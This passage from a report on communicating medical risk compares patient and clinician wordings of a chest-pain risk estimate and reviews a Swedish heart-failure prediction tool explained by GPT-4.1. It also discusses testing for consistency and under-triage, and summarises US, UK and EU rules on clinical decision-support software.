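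> Your first tests do not show a heart attack, but we need more tests to be sure. Out of 100 people with results like yours, about 4 have a heart attack in the next 30 days and about 96 do not. We can't tell in advance which group you are in. This risk is high enough that we recommend a second blood test before you go home. Please stay here until a doctor has given you the result. Tell a nurse straight away if the pain returns or gets worse, or if you feel faint, sweaty or short of breath. If any of this happens after you go home, call an ambulance.

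A clinician needs less explanation and more evidence:

> This patient's 30-day risk of heart attack is 4% (plausible range 3% to 5%), which is above the 2% threshold for further testing. This is not "low risk", a term the 2021 US guideline reserves for a 30-day risk of major cardiac events below 1%. The options under the local protocol are to repeat the troponin test and observe the patient, or to ask cardiology to review. The estimate is based on the patient's age, history, risk factors, normal electrocardiogram (14:10) and normal first troponin (14:20). No required facts are missing, but the second troponin has not yet been taken. The estimate comes from 1,000 similar patients at this hospital, of whom 40 had a heart attack. It has not been tested in patients under 30.

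The patient's version gives both the 4 and the 96, so that the wording doesn't make the risk seem larger or smaller. Only 10 of the 198 decision aids regularly did this. The version has no risk label, but the phrase "high enough that we recommend a second blood test" connects the number to a decision, which is what makes a label useful.

The clinician's version puts the result and the options first. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) describes a study in which intensive care nurses and doctors saw several ways to explain a child's predicted risk of death. The nurses and doctors preferred displays that were easier to process, but also wanted supporting information to help interpret the prediction. Their needs varied with their role and how much they knew about prediction models, which is a reason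 to keep the details available without putting them all at the top.

### Helping patients use the number

Peters, Han and Lee (2025), in *Communicating Numeric Risk Information to Patients*, advise clinicians to describe risk with numbers and not only words. They acknowledge that this can be difficult because clinicians are used to words, many patients struggle with numbers, and the evidence may be uncertain or lack meaningful figures. They add that patients rely on mental shortcuts and that experts can find it hard to imagine lacking their knowledge.

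They advise reducing the effort a patient has to make, explaining what the number means for the decision, acknowledging uncertainty and checking understanding with "teach-back", in which patients explain the information in their own words.

Software can reduce the effort of explaining risk by doing the arithmetic. If a drug lowers someone's risk of a heart attack from 4% to 3%, the message can add that this means one fewer heart attack for every 100 people who take it. A language model might also be good at teach-back. It could ask the patient with chest pain what they plan to do if the pain returns, compare the reply with the hospital's instructions, and alert a nurse if they don't match. This use would need its own tests, since a model that wrongly accepts a reply could do harm.

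Explaining what a number means is harder. In a later paper, summarised in Alzheimer Europe's *Using numerical comparisons to help patients make choices* (2026), Peters and Nadine Jennings suggest putting a medical number next to another number that makes it less abstract.

But a comparison can push people towards a choice. Bonner and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were told that their risk of breast cancer was either above or below average. Those told it was above average were more inclined to choose a treatment that reduces the risk, although both groups had the same risk. The chest pain message therefore compares the patient's risk with the threshold for more testing, which bears directly on the decision, rather than with the average patient's risk.

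### A heart failure tool in Sweden

In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) built a tool that separates calculation from explanation in much this way. It estimates the chance that a patient who has been in hospital with heart failure will die within a year of going home. The estimate is meant to help doctors decide who should get home care, rather than return to hospital, when their condition worsens.

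A conventional prediction model was trained on the records of 30,021 patients in western Sweden, 22% of whom died within the year. It uses 75 facts about each patient, such as age, other illnesses, drugs and blood tests. Its discrimination was about 80%, and its probabilities were well calibrated.

GPT-4.1 then explained the result through four "agents", each with its own instructions and question to answer. The agents received the patient's details, the calculated risk, the cut-off for "high risk" and figures on how well the prediction model performs near that risk. One clinician who had helped develop the tool rated their answers for 10 invented patients on a scale from 1 to 5.

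| Question the agent answered | Reliability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| How certain is the risk prediction? | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| How do I interpret the costs and benefits? | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| How can the uncertainty be reduced? | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| How can future risks be reduced? | 2.6 | 1.7 |

GPT-4.1 was good at describing a number that other software had calculated, but bad at giving advice. The clinician found some of the advice unrealistic and overconfident, with words such as "must" and "shall". This is a good reason to take the instruction in a risk message from a protocol rather than the language model.

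Two outside specialists also tried the tool on the same 10 patient cases. They found the explanations clear and useful, although some added little to the risk score, and reported that the tool didn't give false reassurance. This is weak evidence of safety because no real patients took part and the researchers did not compare the specialists' decisions with and without the explanations.

The 25% cut-off for high risk is also a problem, because the researchers chose it using a statistical measure of accuracy, not by weighing benefits against harms. They did score the benefits and harms in a separate example. Home care scores 1 point for quality of life if the patient dies within the year, and half a point if the patient survives. Standard care scores 0 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. Home care therefore scores higher whatever the patient's risk. If these scores were right,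 the hospital would not need a risk prediction to make the decision, and a language model's explanation would not change that.

### Number, label or both?

A patient who can read and has time to decide should normally get a number and an instruction, because readers often misjudge risks described only in words. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* supports giving words and numbers together rather than words alone, especially when the risks are specific to the patient.

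Bonner and colleagues cite newer studies in which adding a verbal label to a number led people to overestimate the risk. They also report that labels can lead people to make choices that don't match their own values. A tool's designers should therefore have to justify each label, for example by showing that readers make better decisions with it than with the number and instruction alone.

A risk label is easiest to justify as a signal to act. Bonner and colleagues suggest that a category without a number might suit some tasks, such as telling someone at "high risk" that they need to act, but they add that this idea still needs evidence. A cautious design would put the instruction first and the number just below it on the same screen, since many readers never open a link to an explanation.

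Clinicians can use a label among themselves if they all know the cut points. But at a Dutch conference, several told van Maurik and colleagues that they like to give patients results as close to yes or no as possible. That simplifies more than the evidence allows, because test results for Alzheimer's disease always include a grey area. The final version of van Maurik and colleagues' tool lets patients see their risk as a bar chart or as a picture of affected and unaffected people, with a written explanation.

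### Fixed wording or free text?

Fixed wording is safer for the sentences that state the risk, the label and the instruction. A hospital can test those sentences once and know that every patient with the same result will read the same thing. If a language model rewrites them each time, it may replace "4 in 100" with "unlikely" for one patient and "a real possibility" for the next.

Makers can't fully prevent this by instructing the model. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) ran a workshop with companies whose medical products use language models. Its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* lists among the risks that a model's output does not always match what the manufacturer intended, especially without safeguards.

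Free text does have advantages, though. It can answer a patient who asks whether the 4% includes people who smoke, or put the message in simpler language. Free-text answers also improved some models' triage in the experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, but those models had to assess urgency themselves. In the design described here, the calculator and the protocol have already determined it.

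A reasonable compromise is to lock the main message and let the language model answer questions below it. Ordinary software can check each reply for percentages, risk labels and instructions that contradict the locked message. It will miss some problems, such as false reassurance that contains no number or label, so hospital staff also need to read a sample of the conversations.

### When there is no sound number

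A tool should not show a percentage or a risk label if nobody has checked its probabilities against outcomes in similar patients. It can still list the missing facts and recommend a safe next step.

This is the usual situation for someone who describes chest pain to a chatbot at home. An honest reply could be:

> I can't tell whether this pain is coming from your heart. That takes a heart tracing and a blood test, which you can't do at home. If you have chest pain now, call an ambulance. Do not drive yourself to the hospital.

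For this person, an agreed urgency level is better than a percentage. They have one decision to make and little time, and nearly everyone would accept an unnecessary trip to hospital to avoid dying of a heart attack. If they were told "4%", they might wait, even if the figure was correct. A percentage is better for someone deciding whether to take a daily pill for ten years, who has time to think and good reasons to weigh the benefits differently from their neighbour.

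Sending everyone with chest pain to hospital would cause many needless ambulance calls. A triage protocol can reduce these calls with questions about the type of pain, how long it has lasted and other symptoms. The language model can ask these questions and record the answers, but fixed rules should turn the answers into an urgency level. If the person can't answer a question, the rules should assign the most urgent level that their other answers haven't ruled out.

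### Testing the tool before patients use it

Testers should check consistency first. They can run the same case 20 times and check that the number, label and instruction never change. Then they can reword the notes, change details that shouldn't matter and repeat the test in every language the tool supports. Testing only one version of each case could miss faults such as ChatGPT Health's disappearing crisis notice.

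Next comes the under-triage rate, which requires many emergencies. If a tool misses none of n emergencies, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 emergencies without a miss. (A tool that misses 1% of emergencies has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without missing any.)

Testers should report results for each condition separately, because results on 300 obvious strokes don't show how well the tool handles asthma attacks that are still developing. They also need cases in which the patient can safely stay at home, because a tool that sends everyone to hospital has an under-triage rate of zero but is useless for triage.

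People can misunderstand a correct message, and Bonner and colleagues recommend testing risk messages on the people they are for. For the chest pain message, researchers could randomly assign patients to read either "low risk" or the new version, then ask them how likely a heart attack is and over what period, what they would do now, and what would make them call for help. The questions about action matter most, because someone who remembers the risk as 10% but waits for the second blood test has understood the message better than someone who remembers 4% and goes home.

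Testers should report how well people understand a risk message by level of numeracy, because an average can hide poor understanding among the least numerate. Bonner and colleagues report that about 19% of adults across 23 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have numeracy at or below the lowest level. These adults can count, sort and do basic arithmetic, but not much more. If only 42% of them understood a message but 95% of other readers did, the overall figure would still be 85%. Testers can measure numeracy by asking people how good they are with numbers, which is less intimidating than a maths test and predicts understanding almost as well. They should test clinicians in the same way, because a substantial share of clinicians also lack some numerical skills.

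Testing must continue after the tool goes into use. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* warns that users may check a tool's output less as they get used to it being right, so a doctor's review may protect patients less over time. MHRA also found that the language model alone can cause a product's behaviour to shift significantly. A hospital should repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and occasionally slip in cases with known answers to see whether clinicians still notice errors.

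### What US rules require

FDA published revised guidance on clinical decision support on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. But the law firm Covington notes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that many existing policies remain, and does not consider the revision a fundamental shift towards deregulation. The guidance explains how FDA interprets the law and is not itself binding.

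Software for clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must support the clinician's judgement without directing it, and it must let the clinician review the basis for each recommendation.

Software that lists treatment options can meet the third criterion, even if it ranks them, but software that gives a single specific answer does not. FDA applies this limit to risk predictions too. However, FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

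The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions. FDA officials explain in Faruq and Deoras's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that the agency no longer considers urgency under the third criterion. They say it still does under the fourth because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when there is no time to consider other information.

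The table shows how this works in some of the FDA's examples. The digoxin (a heart drug) example appears in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance.

| What the software gives a clinician | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Not a device if it meets the other criteria | Offers options |
| The risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce device rules | Supports planning, with time for review |
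| The risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Device | Urgent |
| A warning of a possible heart attack, from electrocardiogram reports and blood tests | Device | Specific diagnosis and urgent |
| The likelihood of digoxin poisoning, with an antidote recommended for those at "high risk" | Device | Specific treatment and urgent |

In these examples, the urgency and purpose of the output matter, and nothing suggests that FDA treats a label differently from a percentage. The chest pain tool described above would almost certainly be a device, because it uses an electrocardiogram report and a troponin result to help decide whether a patient can go home that night. Offering a list of options would not change this. Its maker might need FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

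A risk message is useful when it gives a clear instruction for an urgent decision, but that instruction is also likely to bring the software under regulation. This seems reasonable, since a wrong instruction is more dangerous than a wrong background fact. But it could also tempt companies to remove a helpful recommendation to avoid medical device rules.

The FDA also recommends that software outside the device category identify the facts it needs, describe in plain language how it was developed and tested, and show the clinician any missing data. In one example, a tool suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision isn't urgent and the tool was trained on 100,000 cases, but it is still a device because doctors can't see which facts it used or which ones mattered most. A probability taken directly from a language model could easily be classed as a device for the same reason, while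 a published formula with visible inputs has a better chance of staying outside the category.

Software that makes recommendations to patients can't use the exemption for clinicians' software. The rules for general chatbots are unclear. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the FDA's 2026 guidance does not directly address medical chatbots, and expects that the agency may publish separate guidance on AI.

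### UK and EU rules

MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* explains that in Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define a medical device by its intended medical purpose, such as diagnosis. According to MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer doesn't claim it has a medical use. A model probably is a device if a company develops or adapts it for medicine, or if its developer makes medical claims about it.

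By this reasoning, a hospital's chest pain tool would probably be a device, while an ordinary chatbot that answers the same question might not be. A dedicated health section such as ChatGPT Health falls between the two. MHRA's text predates that product, and its classification would depend largely on exactly what the company claims about it.

More recent British guidance covers AI scribes, which turn a consultation into notes or letters. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, from July 2026, says that many of these products run on general-purpose language models and can draft discharge summaries and letters to patients. A scribe could therefore change a doctor's "4% within 30 days" to "low risk" even if nobody designed it to assess risk.

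The MHRA expects makers of AI scribes to plan for such misuse. According to the law firm Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, the agency considers a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" inadequate if the maker could have reduced the risk through better design. Bristows adds that the practical consequences for these products are not yet clear. The principle still makes sense, because there is little evidence that readers heed disclaimers.

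In the European Union, whether the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers a tool also depends on the maker's intended purpose, and medical purposes include prediction and prognosis. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an independent body before sale. The makers of the Dutch dementia tool certified it themselves in the lowest risk class before the regulation took effect. A similar tool would probably need an independent assessment now.

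The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI in medical devices that need such an assessment as "high-risk" and adds requirements for it. The label describes the software, not the patient, so a tool that tells most people they are at low risk can itself be high-risk. Yu and colleagues write that the Act sets binding requirements for transparency, safety and accountability, and argue that showing the costs and benefits of each decision helps their tool meet them. This is the developers' view, not a regulator's finding. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, so some of these requirements may change.

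EU law doesn't automatically make a general chatbot a medical device because people ask it about their health. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, but they don't specify how a chatbot should describe a 4% risk. Someone with chest pain could therefore read "low risk" in a general chatbot that no medical regulator has assessed, while a hospital would need to show that its own tool is safe before using it to give that person the same message.
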